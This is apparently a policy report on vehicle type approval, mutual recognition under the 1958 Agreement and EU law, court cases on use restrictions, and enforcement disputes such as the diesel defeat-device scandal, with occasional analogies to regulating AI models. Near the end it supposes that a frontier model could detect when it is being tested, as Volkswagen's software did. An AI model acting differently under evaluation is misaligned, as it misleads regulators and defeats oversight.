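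A few months after the trailer judgment, the court considered a rule that allowed some use of a product, but perhaps not much. In August 2004 Percy Mickelsson and Joakim Roos rode jet skis on Swedish waters where a regulation about three weeks old prohibited them. The regulation allowed jet skis only on "general navigable waterways" and any other waters that the county authorities opened. It required the authorities to open waters where jet skis would do little harm, such as those already busy with other human activity or those of little natural value away from homes, but at the time they had not opened any.

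Directive 94/25, the EU law on recreational boats, did not protect the two riders. It had not yet taken effect for jet skis, and it expressly let member states restrict navigation to protect the environment or keep waterways safe, provided the rules did not require changes to boats that complied with it. The same distinction between restricting use and requiring changes to the product decided the steering-wheel cases for new cars. Sweden wanted jet skis to stay out of certain waters and had no objection to how they were made.

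The treaty was more of a problem for Sweden. According to the government, riders could still use at least 300 waterways along the coast and on the large lakes. The riders and the Commission replied that these were lanes for heavy commercial traffic, dangerous for jet skis, and that most of Sweden's navigable waters lay outside them.

In *Åklagaren v Percy Mickelsson and Joakim Roos* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a use rule is a barrier if it stops people from using a product for its "specific and inherent purposes" or greatly restricts its use. It left the Swedish court to decide whether the rule in that case did either.

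If it was, Sweden could still justify the rule by the need to protect wildlife and people from noise and disturbance. But the regulation implied that jet skis did no unacceptable harm on the waters the counties were supposed to open, so continuing to ban them there went further than environmental protection required. The rule was proportionate only if the authorities had a duty to open suitable waters and did so within a reasonable time. If they later opened the waters where the two men had ridden, the men had to be allowed to rely on that.

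Italy banned its own riders from using motorcycle trailers, without exception, and won its case outright. Sweden wrote exceptions into its rule and had to show that it had honored them. A government that writes exceptions into a ban concedes that some uses are harmless, and then has to permit them in practice. That is a better lesson to draw from the two cases than that a blunt ban is easier to defend.

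### Lorries in the Inn valley

Austria has spent more than twenty years defending limits on lorries in the Tyrol, where the A12 motorway through the Inn valley is one of the main land routes between southern Germany and northern Italy. Its bans hindered trade in the goods the lorries carried, which the treaty protects along with trade in the lorries themselves. They hardly affected anyone's ability to sell a lorry, and Austria did not object to the lorries' design.

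According to the case summary *C-28/09 Commission v Austria*, the authorities decided to limit traffic in 2003 after a monitoring station at Vomp recorded too much nitrogen dioxide. They chose a "sectoral" ban, which kept heavy lorries carrying certain goods off part of the motorway. The aim was to move those goods to the railway.

The court ruled against the first sectoral ban in 2005. A report on the judgment, *Europees Hof veroordeelt Oostenrijks verbod op lorry's*, quotes the judges as calling a total ban on a vital stretch of motorway "so radical a measure". They accepted that EU environmental law could justify restrictions but found this ban disproportionate.

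Austria introduced another sectoral ban for lorries of over 7.5 tonnes, and the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) went against that one too. The judges agreed that fewer lorries would mean cleaner air, but objected that Austria had not done enough with gentler measures first. According to Transport & Environment's *ECJ rules Austrian lorry ban illegal*, they suggested that Austria could replace its variable speed limit with a fixed one of 100 km/h, charge dirtier lorries higher tolls, raise the tax on diesel, or extend its existing ban on the most polluting lorries to more Euro classes. The last of these is also a ban, but unlike a sectoral ban, it targets the source of the pollution and doesn't stop a clean lorry because of its cargo.

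Austria also had to meet EU limits on air pollution, and in 2016 the Commission was about to sue it because the Tyrol systematically exceeded those for nitrogen dioxide. Austria tightened its existing bans and added others, and the area has complied since 2020. Italy, whose exporters depend on the route, then sued Austria, which member states rarely do to each other. The court heard the case in April 2026.

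In July 2026, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona proposed that the Court of Justice of the European Union uphold Italy's case against three of the four measures. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges. His reasons are in the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-524/24* (2026).

The night ban keeps heavy lorries off 84 kilometres of the A12. Austria's purpose is to shift emissions to the daytime, when the air disperses them better. But Austria exempted local and regional lorries, arguing that they had no other route to certain areas. The Advocate General found this inconsistent, because drivers only have to wait until morning, so the lack of another route is irrelevant. Austria should also have studied alternatives and checked the latest health data before applying the ban all year.

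The Advocate General viewed the sectoral ban more favourably. Its exceptions seemed consistent to the Advocate General, and the ban could help the environment. But in 2021, as air quality along the whole route began to meet the limits, Austria should have examined whether it could relax this ban or another. A use rule that is proportionate when adopted can therefore become unlawful as conditions improve, even if its text stays the same.

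The winter ban applied for eight hours on Saturdays, for about two months from January, to lorries bound for Italy, Germany or countries beyond them. Austria said it needed the ban for road safety and to keep traffic moving. The Advocate General considered it discriminatory because it depended on whether a lorry's destination was abroad. He also considered the combined effect of Austria's bans. Heavy lorries could travel without restriction for only about 77 of the 168 hours in a week, and much of the Saturday congestion came from Austria's other restrictions.

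The Advocate General would let Austria keep "dosing", which slows the flow of southbound lorries entering from Germany on days announced in advance. Italy described it as a cap of 300 lorries an hour. Austria replied that it set no fixed number and only lowered the speed limit on certain stretches for a few hours when it forecast congestion. If Austria's account is right, the Advocate General saw nothing to criticise, and Italy had not shown that dosing restricted imports.

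The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. News.at's *Transit* (2026) reported that the judgment was due in late autumn or early 2027, and that the court usually follows its Advocates General. *Analysis of the Opinion in Case C-524/24* (2026), by the Alpine protection campaign group CIPRA, assumes the court will follow the Opinion and examines the consequences.

### When a use rule does the work of a refusal

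One could object that separating approval from rules on use is a formality, since a government that may not refuse an approved product can still forbid people to use it. The trailer case largely supports this objection. Italy's highway code shut a whole class of product out of the Italian market, and the court upheld the ban even though it plainly acknowledged that effect.

But Italy had to give a reason that would stand up in court. A government that turned away an approved headlamp could not defend the refusal in this way, because the common requirements already settle whether the headlamp is safe. A government can therefore ban a use in more situations than it can refuse an approved product, but the ban can be challenged in court. The challenger must first show that the rule hinders trade, which the Commission could not do for ordinary trailers and Italy has apparently not done for dosing.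 The government must then show that the rule suits its aim and goes no further than necessary.

Where the approval rules do cover a feature, the Paris judgment makes them harder to evade. Under the judgment, local limits on circulation are allowed, but the directive forbids governments to use traffic rules to keep compliant vehicles off the market. A country that registered a car and then banned it from every road because of its emissions would presumably violate that prohibition.

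The cases give little guidance on what lies in between. Suppose every large city in a country bans the same approved diesel car. Each ban is local and leaves the owner plenty of other roads, but together they could destroy demand for the car as effectively as Italy's highway code did for trailers. The Advocate General's arithmetic on the Brenner route suggests that judges may add restrictions together. But Austria imposed all of those restrictions, and it is less clear that a court would hold one city responsible for the combined effect of bans in twenty. Denmark's question about when a restriction becomes severe enough still has no numerical answer, and national courts have to settle it case by case.

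The effect of a restriction also depends on how many uses the product has. A jet ski confined to shipping lanes is nearly useless, but an ordinary trailer that may not be towed by a motorcycle can still be towed by a car. A general-purpose AI model is more like the trailer. If judges reasoned about models in the same way, a country could forbid using them to mark exams or sift job applications without coming close to shutting them out of its market. Countries could then restrict models more freely than jet skis, with less need to justify each restriction.

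The 1958 Agreement has no equivalent of these tests, since it doesn't require a country's traffic rules to be proportionate. A carmaker could not seek arbitration under it, but a government could if it thought another country's rules had made its approvals worthless, unless that country had opted out of arbitration.

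## What happens when countries distrust each other's approvals?

A country that accepts foreign approvals will eventually find an approved product that it thinks should have failed. The 1958 Agreement's procedure for this begins with the country notifying the authority that granted the approval, so an authority that made a mistake is also the first to investigate it.

### The remedies in the treaty

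Suppose inspectors in Japan find that a headlamp with a Dutch approval dazzles oncoming drivers more than the UN Regulation allows. Under Article 4, Japan must tell the Dutch authority, which must make sure that the maker corrects the fault. Because the lamp breaches a technical requirement, the Dutch authority must also inform all the other parties at once and keep them up to date. After considering how much the fault matters for safety, the environment, energy use or theft protection, Japan and any other party may each ban the sale and use of the lamp until the maker has corrected it. A temporary national ban on an approved product that turns out to be unsafe or non-compliant is called a safeguard measure.

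If the product still breaches the rule after three months, the approving authority must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. It can allow up to three more months unless any other country that applies the Regulation objects. For faults in markings, paperwork or factory controls, the limit is six months.

An earlier text of the treaty, published in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1976), required the approving country to correct the fault but, unlike the current version, set no deadline. During negotiations on the current version, Australia and the United Kingdom proposed strengthening the article, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *The conformance regime in the revised 1958 Agreement*.

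The procedure works best when the approving authority agrees that there is a fault, but it may disagree in good faith. According to 2007 guidance from UNECE, technical services interpret the wording of Regulations every day, mostly on a sound basis. Under Schedule 6, the two authorities first compare how they tested the product. If they still disagree, the question goes to the WP.29 specialist group for that subject, which tries to reach a unanimous view. If the existing wording can't settle the matter, the group proposes an amendment and the countries vote on it. Binding arbitration covers disputes about the treaty itself but not about what a Regulation means, so no outside arbitrator decides whether the headlamp should have passed.

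Article 4 also applies only to products that do not match their approval or the Regulation. If a headlamp passes every test and still proves dangerous, the treaty does not provide for an emergency ban. The importing country would have to get the Regulation changed or stop applying it.

### Russia and the trucks approved in Spain

There seems to be no public count of how often countries have used Article 4. WP.29 has a standing agenda item for exchanging information on defects and non-compliance, but countries often submit nothing under it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of information on enforcement of issues on defects and non-compliance* (2020) lists no filings for the November 2020 session, and the website's pages for June 2021, November 2021, March 2022 and March 2023 list none either. Countries may still have used the article, since two authorities can settle a case between themselves.

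The November 2025 session received three filings, all arising from Russian complaints about trucks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Non-compliance of commercial vehicles with UN Regulations* (2025), Russia had told Spain that trucks with Spanish approvals did not comply with four UN Regulations, including those on noise and on the guards that stop cars and cyclists from going under a truck. Russia's representative said that Spain had not replied and, citing Article 4, announced that Russia would not accept Spanish approvals for the manufacturers concerned until the matter was clear.

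Spain answered that it had checked the approval files and audited the manufacturer's headquarters in October, but had not found enough to justify withdrawing the approvals. WP.29 thanked both countries and invited them to keep cooperating.

Article 4 lets a country ban the products that do not conform. Russia seems to have gone further by refusing every vehicle approval that Spain had granted to certain manufacturers. WP.29 did not rule on whether Russia had exceeded Article 4, or on whether the trucks were too loud.

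Russia may also have had commercial reasons. In July 2025 its regulator, Rosstandart, stopped sales of trucks from the Chinese makers Dongfeng, Foton, FAW and Sitrak. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Imports of Chinese Trucks Over Alleged Safety Violations* (2025) reported that inspectors had cited poor braking and faulty seat-belt mountings. OSW's *Russia is grappling with an influx of Chinese-made cars* (2025), from a Polish state research centre, describes the ban as one of a series of measures that began in October 2024 with a steep rise in the recycling fee on imported cars. Earlier in 2025, Russia had blocked a truck model from another Chinese maker, Shacman, under a safeguard clause in the rules of its own customs union, according to Interfax's *Russia bans imports, sales of Shacman SX3258 trucks* (2025). WP.29's record does not name the makers with Spanish approvals, so they may not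 be the companies in these reports. The safety complaints may also be accurate, even if Russia wanted fewer imports.

Recognition also depends on authorities answering one another's letters. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Concerning nonfulfillment of the 1958 Geneva Agreement provisions by some Contracting Parties* (2023), Russia complained that some countries were avoiding inspections of Russian factories, which put the factories' approvals at risk, and that its requests to confirm that approvals were genuine had gone unanswered. Unless an approval was in the shared database DETA, Russia would treat it as never granted if no answer came within 30 days, a rule that is not in the treaty.

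Some countries have asked for extra paperwork without alleging any fault. In March 2021 the European tyre makers' organisation told WP.29 that several countries were demanding additional documents for tyres that already had UN approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 restated Article 3, which forbids this, and asked countries to report any obstacles to recognition. Carmakers, motorcycle makers and parts suppliers supported the complaint but had not run into the problem themselves, so it was probably not widespread.

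### Mercedes and the banned refrigerant

EU law gives a distrustful country more options than the treaty does. Under the directive in force until 2020, a member state could refuse to register a new vehicle for up to six months if it met all the rules but seriously endangered road safety, health or the environment. The state had to notify the manufacturer, the other member states and the Commission. France tried this in 2013 with Mercedes cars that Germany had approved.

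The dispute was about the gas in the cars' air conditioning. From January 2011, member states could no longer approve a new type of car if its refrigerant had a global warming potential above 150, where carbon dioxide counts as 1. The usual gas, R134a, had a potential of about 1,300. Carmakers had settled on a replacement, R1234yf, with a potential of 4. The 2011 tsunami in Japan disrupted its supply, so the Commission agreed not to enforce the rule against member states until the end of 2012.

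The German authority, KBA, approved three new Mercedes types on the understanding that they would use the new gas, R1234yf. In September 2012 the manufacturer, Daimler, told the German authorities that it would go back to R134a because tests by Daimler and others had suggested that R1234yf could catch fire and release highly toxic fumes. Between 1 January and 26 June 2013, Daimler sold 133,713 cars that did not match their approvals.

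In March 2013 KBA ordered Daimler to make the cars comply by the end of June or lose the approvals. Daimler instead stopped making the three types. By then KBA had agreed to extend a 2008 approval, for a type called 245G, to new variants that used the old refrigerant, R134a. Because the 2008 approval predated the refrigerant limit, cars covered by it could use R134a until 2017.

France refused to issue the codes that buyers needed to register the cars. When a judge in Versailles suspended that refusal, the environment minister invoked the safeguard clause on 26 July 2013 to ban their registration. The Commission planned to decide on the ban in September, according to Agence Europe's *Prohibition registering certain Mercedes in France* (2013), but a judge at the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, suspended it on 27 August. The court annulled the ban in May 2014. It had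 held up about 5,000 cars, according to the trade news site Just Auto.

The minister argued that Daimler was getting around the approval procedure and gaining an unfair advantage, since the old gas was cheaper. The Conseil d'Etat held that neither was a ground for a safeguard measure. The minister also argued that each car would add the equivalent of 629 kilograms of carbon dioxide over twelve years. The court did not accept that Daimler's cars caused serious harm to the environment, because they were a tiny part of the French fleet and fewer than 6% of the new-model cars registered in France that year used a compliant gas.

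The Commission took Germany to court in December 2016. In *Commission v Germany* (2018), the European Court of Justice accepted that an authority may hold off on a recall while it tests for a serious safety risk, if the manufacturer has backed up its warning with good evidence. But the authority must act as soon as possible if the tests don't confirm the risk. The German authorities had concluded by October 2013 that a serious risk was not significantly likely, yet KBA didn't order Daimler to convert the 133,713 cars until March 2017. The court ruled that Germany had acted too late and had failed to penalise Daimler.

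The Commission lost on the extension of the 2008 approval. It had argued that Daimler was selling the same cars under an older name, but it relied on trade names such as "A-Class" and didn't show that the cars were technically identical. The law also let manufacturers decide how much a "type" covered, and EU legislation had already described the criteria for a new type as "too vague".

France had therefore blocked cars whose approval the EU court later declined to condemn. Most of the cars that did breach their approvals were already with customers by the time the minister acted. The safeguard clause was designed for dangerous products, whereas France's real complaint was that Germany was applying the rules too generously. Under the directive, France could ask Germany to check the cars, but Germany would then have had six months to act. The Commission could sue Germany, but that took until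 2018. The Commission later sent Germany a formal notice for failing to act on the judgment, according to Cooling Post's *EC urges Germany to comply with MAC directive judgement*.

The dispute over what counts as a new type would matter for AI too. If an older approval came with easier conditions, a developer would have good reason to present its next frontier model as a new version of the approved one.

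### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the gap by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, which regulators call a defeat device.

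European diesel cars exceeded their emission limits on the road even without such software. In 2016 the British transport department published road tests of popular diesel models. Cars approved under the Euro 6 standard emitted about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on average, against a laboratory limit of 80. Older Euro 5 cars averaged about 1,135 milligrams, against a limit of 180. The department found no evidence that any manufacturer outside the Volkswagen group had used software like Volkswagen's.

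Volkswagen had cheated on the test, and the test was a poor guide to pollution on the road even when nobody cheated. The EU dealt with the second problem by adding a road test. Paris, Brussels and Madrid then challenged that test's generous limits.

A country that distrusted these approvals could do little about them. The Volkswagen group had obtained its approvals in Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, and each of those countries was responsible for penalising the company over the cars it had approved. In December 2016 the Commission opened proceedings against all four for not applying their penalties. American authorities, who had no duty to accept a German certificate, had meanwhile pursued Volkswagen under their own law and agreed settlements worth billions of dollars.

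Noise tests may be open to the same trick. At the November 2025 meeting, Russia reported that the electronics in some trucks kept the engine from reaching the speed required for the noise test in fifth gear. In higher gears, where the restriction didn't apply, the trucks exceeded the noise limit. Russia wanted WP.29 to change the test, and WP.29 asked Russia for a detailed technical report.

### Germany against Italy over Fiat

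After the Volkswagen affair, KBA tested diesel cars from other manufacturers, including some that Italy had approved. In 2016 it reported that software in a 2.0-litre Fiat diesel switched off the emission controls after 22 minutes. Gardner Web's *Germany Wants EC to Mediate Dispute Over Fiat Diesel Emissions* explains that the official test lasted about 20 minutes. According to Just Auto, the Italian authorities rejected Germany's concerns, and Germany then turned to the Commission.

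The Commission could mediate but could not overrule Italy's approval. By January 2017 Germany wanted recalls of the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblò and the Jeep Renegade. The Commission complained that it had repeatedly asked Italy for convincing answers, according to ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017). ANSA reported that the mediation ended on 14 March, with Germany and Italy agreeing on a "need to take measures". The Commission said it could still act if Italy was not applying EU rules correctly.

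On 17 May 2017 the European Commission sent Italy a letter of formal notice, the first step towards a court case, over its handling of Fiat Chrysler's emission controls. Italy's transport minister, Graziano Delrio, had asked the Commission to wait and insisted that the material Italy had supplied showed a correct approval process, according to Arab News' *EU starts action against Italy over Fiat Chrysler emissions*. In the Commission's *Car emissions*, the industry commissioner, Elżbieta Bieńkowska, argued that enforcement "can no longer be left solely to individual Member States".

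In December 2021, more than five years after KBA's tests, the Commission took the next step and sent Italy a reasoned opinion. By then Italy had ordered a recall but had still not applied its penalties, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate European Commission asks for application of rules on penalties*. The Commission gave Italy two months to respond.

While Germany was pressing Italy to act against Fiat, the Commission was suing Germany for going easy on Daimler. Neither government was quick to punish a manufacturer with factories and jobs at home, but KBA was willing to examine a foreign competitor's cars. Although its motives may have been mixed, its tests brought the issue to light. A rival authority is a useful inspector because it may be willing to examine products that the home authority is reluctant to challenge.

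### Why an approver may go easy

In each of these disputes, the authority that had approved the cars was also responsible for finding faults in them. To withdraw an approval, it would have to admit that it had missed something or responded too slowly, and it would often harm an important employer. Delay also harmed other countries, since the cars were on their roads too.

Carmakers also choose their approval authority. A Daily Herald report on the Fiat dispute explained that a maker could pick the EU country where it wanted its emissions tested, and that some regulators might be stricter than others. Authorities and technical services charge fees, so an authority known for being difficult could lose business to one with a better reputation among manufacturers. Technical services depend even more directly on their customers.

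The 1958 Agreement limits shopping around for approval a little. A maker may submit each type of product to only one authority, so it can't send the same headlamp to five and keep the best result. On request, an authority must also send other countries a list of the products it has refused to approve. But a maker can still choose a lenient authority for its one application.

Manufacturers have an incentive to seek out lenient authorities, but there is less evidence that they do so than the incentive would suggest. A company may choose an authority because it is quick, knows a technology well or works in the right language. Daimler and Fiat went to their home authorities, and Volkswagen obtained many of its approvals in Germany. The disputes are therefore clearer evidence that authorities are reluctant to punish their own country's manufacturers than that manufacturers seek out the most lenient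 authority. Taking away the choice of authority would not remove that reluctance, and could make it worse if every manufacturer had to apply at home.

### What the EU changed in 2018

The EU replaced its 2007 directive, whose title described a framework for "the approval" of vehicles, with Regulation (EU) 2018/858. The new title, as the Council of the EU cites it, adds "market surveillance", and most of the reform concerns what happens after approval.

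Each member state must now check a minimum number of vehicles on its own market, whichever country approved them. The minimum is normally one for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year. The Commission can buy and test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. It also assesses how approval authorities do their work, and the authorities review one another's supervision of technical services.

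With these powers, the Commission could have tested the Fiat cars and imposed its own fine without first persuading Italy that the software was illegal. In the Mercedes case, it could have acted against Daimler without first suing Germany for failing to do so.

After the reform, makers still choose where to apply, pay for the approval, and deal first with the authority that granted it. This seems a reasonable compromise. A single EU approval agency would have removed the choice of authority, but also the rival authorities that might catch its mistakes.

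The new system's effectiveness is harder to judge. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reviewed the EU's response to the diesel scandal in February 2019, more than a year before the Regulation applied. A good test would compare how often a country's market checks find faults in cars it approved itself and in cars approved elsewhere. If the national bias in these disputes persists, the checks should find faults more often in cars approved elsewhere. This would be a better test than counting fines, because a small number could mean either that manufacturers comply or that inspectors miss violations.

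### Was separating approval from use to blame?

Defenders of the vehicle system can reply that the diesel scandal was a failure of vehicle approval. The emissions limits were clear, the software was illegal, and authorities neglected to look for it or punish it. Changing national rules on use, such as speed limits or driving licences, would not have helped. The remedy was better testing and enforcement, which the EU adopted.

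This is mostly right. The separation even helped, because cities could keep dirty diesels out of their centres without waiting for anyone to withdraw an approval.

A country can separate approval from use and still test every import itself. Under mutual recognition, 27 other countries gave up that test, so one authority's failure affected the roads in all of them. Recognition is attractive because one test replaces many, but this also removes the extra tests that might have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The cheating came to light in the United States, which does not recognise European approvals. The EU's 2018 reform restores some of the duplicate testing by checking a sample of cars already on sale, which costs much less than having every country test every model.

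Another weakness in the reply is its assumption that the test is sound. An approval is useful to other countries only if the product behaves on their roads roughly as it did in the laboratory. Unlike a brake, Volkswagen's software could detect when the car was in a laboratory, so the approval layer certified behaviour that drivers would never see. Better enforcement catches this only if somebody also tests the product in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did. Regulators of frontier models would face a harder version of this problem, because a model that can follow a conversation may be able to work out that it is being tested even if nobody wrote software for that purpose.

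## What has shared approval done for trade and safety?

Supporters of shared approval argue that it makes cars cheaper to sell abroad without making them less safe. Economists have tested the trade claim directly, using the history of the 1958 Agreement. The safety claim is harder to test, and the best evidence comes from comparing European cars with American ones, which are built to different rules.

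### Trade after joining the 1958 Agreement

Countries joined the treaty in different years, so a researcher can compare their trade before and after. Freund and Oliver (2015), in *Gains from Convergence in US and EU Auto Regulations*, did this for passenger cars between 1970 and 2013, a period in which 41 countries joined. Greece joined in 1992, for example, so they asked whether its car trade with other members then grew faster than its trade with similar countries outside the treaty. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The equation is:

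ln(exports from i to j in year t) = γ_it + γ_jt + γ_ij + β × UN58_ijt + ε_ijt

UN58 equals 1 in years when both countries belong to the treaty and 0 otherwise. γ_it controls for anything that affects all of the exporter's sales in a given year, such as a jump in productivity, and γ_jt does the same for demand in the importing country. γ_ij controls for whatever stays constant between the two countries, such as distance. β then measures the extra trade that comes with shared membership, and ε is the error term.

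Freund and Oliver estimated β at 0.205, which means about 23% more trade. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.118 and a 95% range from about 3% less trade to about 55% more. In their abstract, they describe the effect as only slightly smaller than that of joining the European Union, but their figures imply that joining raised car trade by about 94%.

A country whose car trade with members is already growing may be more likely to join, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Freund and Oliver checked for this using the ten members that drive on the left. A carmaker selling in both Germany and Japan must build two versions of a car with or without the treaty, so the treaty should increase trade less between countries that drive on opposite sides. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero between those countries and rose to 47% between countries that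 drive on the same side.

The check makes it more likely that the treaty itself increased trade. Recognition spares a maker from repeating a brake test whichever side the steering wheel is on, so if cheaper testing were the main benefit, trade should also have grown between Germany and Japan, which drive on opposite sides of the road. Most of the gain probably comes from building one car for several markets, which takes common rules as well as accepted certificates. The study can't separate the effects of common rules and accepted certificates because members of the treaty get both.

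Small exporters gained most. The estimates imply a rise of about 35% for a country with the American share of world car exports, but only 7% for Germany and Japan. Freund and Oliver concluded that harmonising European and American rules would increase car trade between Europe and the United States by at least 20%.

This forecast is uncertain for two reasons. The study counts a country as a member from the year it joined, although South Korea and Thailand applied no UN Regulations at first, and this probably makes the estimate too low. The data also end in 2013, five years before countries began recognising approvals of whole cars, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis since.

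Other estimates rely on what companies report. In 2009 the consultancy Ecorys surveyed 5,500 firms and calculated that differences in rules worked like a tariff of about 25% on cars crossing the Atlantic. According to Freund and Oliver, its model then predicted that trade would rise by about 10% if those differences disappeared. A later study by CAR, an American automotive research centre, collected data on development costs from manufacturers, according to AftermarketNews' *Billions could be saved each year through automotive safety regulatory convergence*. Carmakers know these costs best, but they also want the rules to converge.

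### European and American cars in the same crashes

Injury rates in Europe and America reflect roads and driving habits as well as the cars themselves. A car may have a worse record because people drive it faster or don't wear seat belts. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) therefore estimated how each group of cars would perform in the same crashes. The University of Michigan led the work with SAFER, a Swedish vehicle safety centre, and partners in France and Britain. An American carmakers' association paid for it.

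The team combined detailed crash investigations from the United States, Britain, France and Germany with a sample from a wider European project. They included only cars from model year 2003 onwards and front-seat occupants aged 13 or over. For each group of cars, they built a statistical model of an occupant's risk of death or serious injury. The model for front and side crashes accounted for the change in speed, the direction of the impact, the occupant's age and belt use, and what the car hit. The team then applied each model to both the American and the European crashes.

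The results below come from the journal version, *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018). The last column gives the probability that the true gap between the two groups of cars is smaller than two percentage points.

| Crashes | Risk in EU cars | Risk in US cars | Probability of a gap under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, US | 2.3% | 3.5% | 59% |
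| Front and side, EU | 5.2% | 6.5% | 39% |
| Rollover, US | 12.8% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Rollover, EU | 10.3% | 6.7% | 25% |

European cars probably protect their occupants better in front and side crashes, and American cars probably do so in rollovers. These differences are very uncertain, and the 95% range for each of the four gaps includes zero. Flannagan and colleagues warn that this does not show the cars to be equally safe, since a small or noisy sample would produce the same result. They also tested whether the two models were identical and firmly rejected this for both kinds of crash.

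The two-point margin was only an illustration, and negotiators were left to choose a real one. Two points is also generous, because a car with a 5.4% risk would count as equivalent to one with a 3.5% risk, although its occupants would be about 50% more likely to suffer a serious injury.

Campaigners have quoted the study selectively. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety non-profit in Brussels, calculated in its *Briefing* that a typical European car on American roads was 33% safer in front and side crashes. By the same calculation, the American car was about 45% safer in a rollover.

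Flannagan and colleagues also studied equipment that helps drivers avoid crashes. For headlamps, they used the weeks around the autumn clock change, when the same early-morning hour switches between dark and light while people's habits stay much the same. Darkness increased pedestrian deaths by about a third less in the United States than in eight EU countries, possibly because American headlamps make pedestrians easier to see, but the uncertainty range again included no difference. European mirrors seemed to do better than American ones. The United States requires a flat mirror on the driver's side, whereas the EU also allows curved ones, and American drivers had relatively more lane-change crashes on that side. The European mirror data came only from Britain and Portugal.

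This is hard to predict from the rules. Freund and Oliver call the American crash tests tougher because cars must protect people who are not wearing seat belts. Yet unbelted occupants were among those who fared better in European cars in front and side crashes.

The study therefore gives little support for treating the two sets of rules as equivalent or for calling either one safer. The cars it covers are also getting old, and it had too little data to cover pedestrians and cyclists. Flannagan and colleagues add that buyers in one region may choose safer models, or that consumer crash ratings may influence designs more than the law does.

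### Accepting a test or accepting a standard

Under the 1958 Agreement, countries accept one another's tests against a rule they all apply. Accepting another country's standard goes further, because the importing country admits products that meet a rule it does not apply and may not have helped write.

Freund and Oliver give the example of the small lamps that mark a vehicle's width. The front ones must be amber in the United States and white in the EU, so a white lamp fails the American rule however carefully it is tested. If each side accepted the other's standards, both colours would be legal in both places. That may be harmless for lamps, but the same approach to crash protection would let manufacturers choose whichever standard costs them less to meet.

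Freund and Oliver nevertheless prefer this route for Europe and America. They expect the economic gains to be similar to those from common rules if the safety and environmental results are the same. This route would also be easier, since joining the 1958 Agreement would probably require the United States to set up a government body to approve cars. Their argument depends mostly on the results being the same, and they support that condition with national death rates, which are a poor measure of how safe the cars are.

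Earlier trade deals limited the risk by recognizing foreign rules only within set limits. South Korea agreed to admit up to 25,000 cars built to American rules from each manufacturer, and Canada's agreement with the EU listed 17 UN safety regulations that Canada would accept as alternatives to its own.

### The EU-US statement of August 2025

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) covers both kinds of recognition. For radio equipment, the EU reaffirmed that American testing bodies can be authorised to check products against EU requirements. For cars, the two sides "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards", which would mean each side admitting cars built to the other's rules.

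The text does not require either side to do this. Argus Media reported that changing car standards would need new EU legislation, and that the talks would probably focus on how the two sides test and certify cars.

In October 2025 Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam and more than 75 civil society groups asked EU ministers and lawmakers to drop the idea of accepting US vehicle standards. Their letter, ETSC's *The intention to accept lower US vehicle standards risks increasing deaths* (2025), objects that American rules do not guarantee automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance or car fronts that deform when they hit a pedestrian. The signatories expected more heavy pickups on European streets, and feared that BMW, Mercedes and Stellantis would move production to America and ship cars back under weaker rules. They also asked who would be accountable for a car certified by its own maker. They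 wanted the EU and the US to develop common rules through the 1998 Agreement instead.

The point about pedestrians is the strongest, because the crash study can't be used to rebut it. The cities could restrict large vehicles through their own traffic rules, but a traffic warden cannot tell whether a bonnet will deform on impact. They could perhaps exclude cars certified to American rules, as they now exclude cars by Euro emissions standard, though the US government would surely complain that this withdrew the recognition it had won.

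The EU and the US do not appear to have agreed on car standards by early December 2026. On 16 June, the European Parliament passed the two laws needed for the EU's tariff commitments, according to its *EU-US trade* (2026). But a Commission spokesperson quoted by WardsAuto said recognition of car standards was still to be agreed.

The EU and the United States have also argued over individual vehicle approval, a procedure for small numbers of imported or customised vehicles. Importers use it to bring in American pickups, and the Commission wants to tighten it. The American ambassador to the EU warned that tightening it could jeopardise the trade deal (Vimal, 2026, *EU rules draw US automaker pushback*).

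American and EU car rules are moving apart. By July 2026 American regulators were considering whether to drop the steering-wheel requirement for driverless cars, while the EU had begun to require a camera that watches the driver (Popa, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, 2026). In November, European Parliament committees backed further requirements, including a system to detect children left in cars (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*, 2026). Unless an agreement specified which versions of the rules it covered, each side would also be accepting the other's future changes.

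### Why road deaths do not settle it

Both sides of the argument cite road death figures. The October letter credits EU vehicle rules with supporting a 36% fall in road deaths since 2010, while American deaths rose by 30%. Freund and Oliver compared deaths per 100,000 vehicles in a single year and found 15.8 in the EU and 13.6 in the United States, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjusting for income, they found almost no gap.

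Neither comparison isolates the effect of vehicle rules, let alone of shared approval. EU countries apply largely the same vehicle rules, yet their death rates differ widely in Freund and Oliver's data, where income per person explains more than half of the variation across EU countries and American states. Richer places tend to have newer cars, better roads and stricter policing. A new technical rule also takes years to affect the overall death rate, because most cars on the road were built before it.

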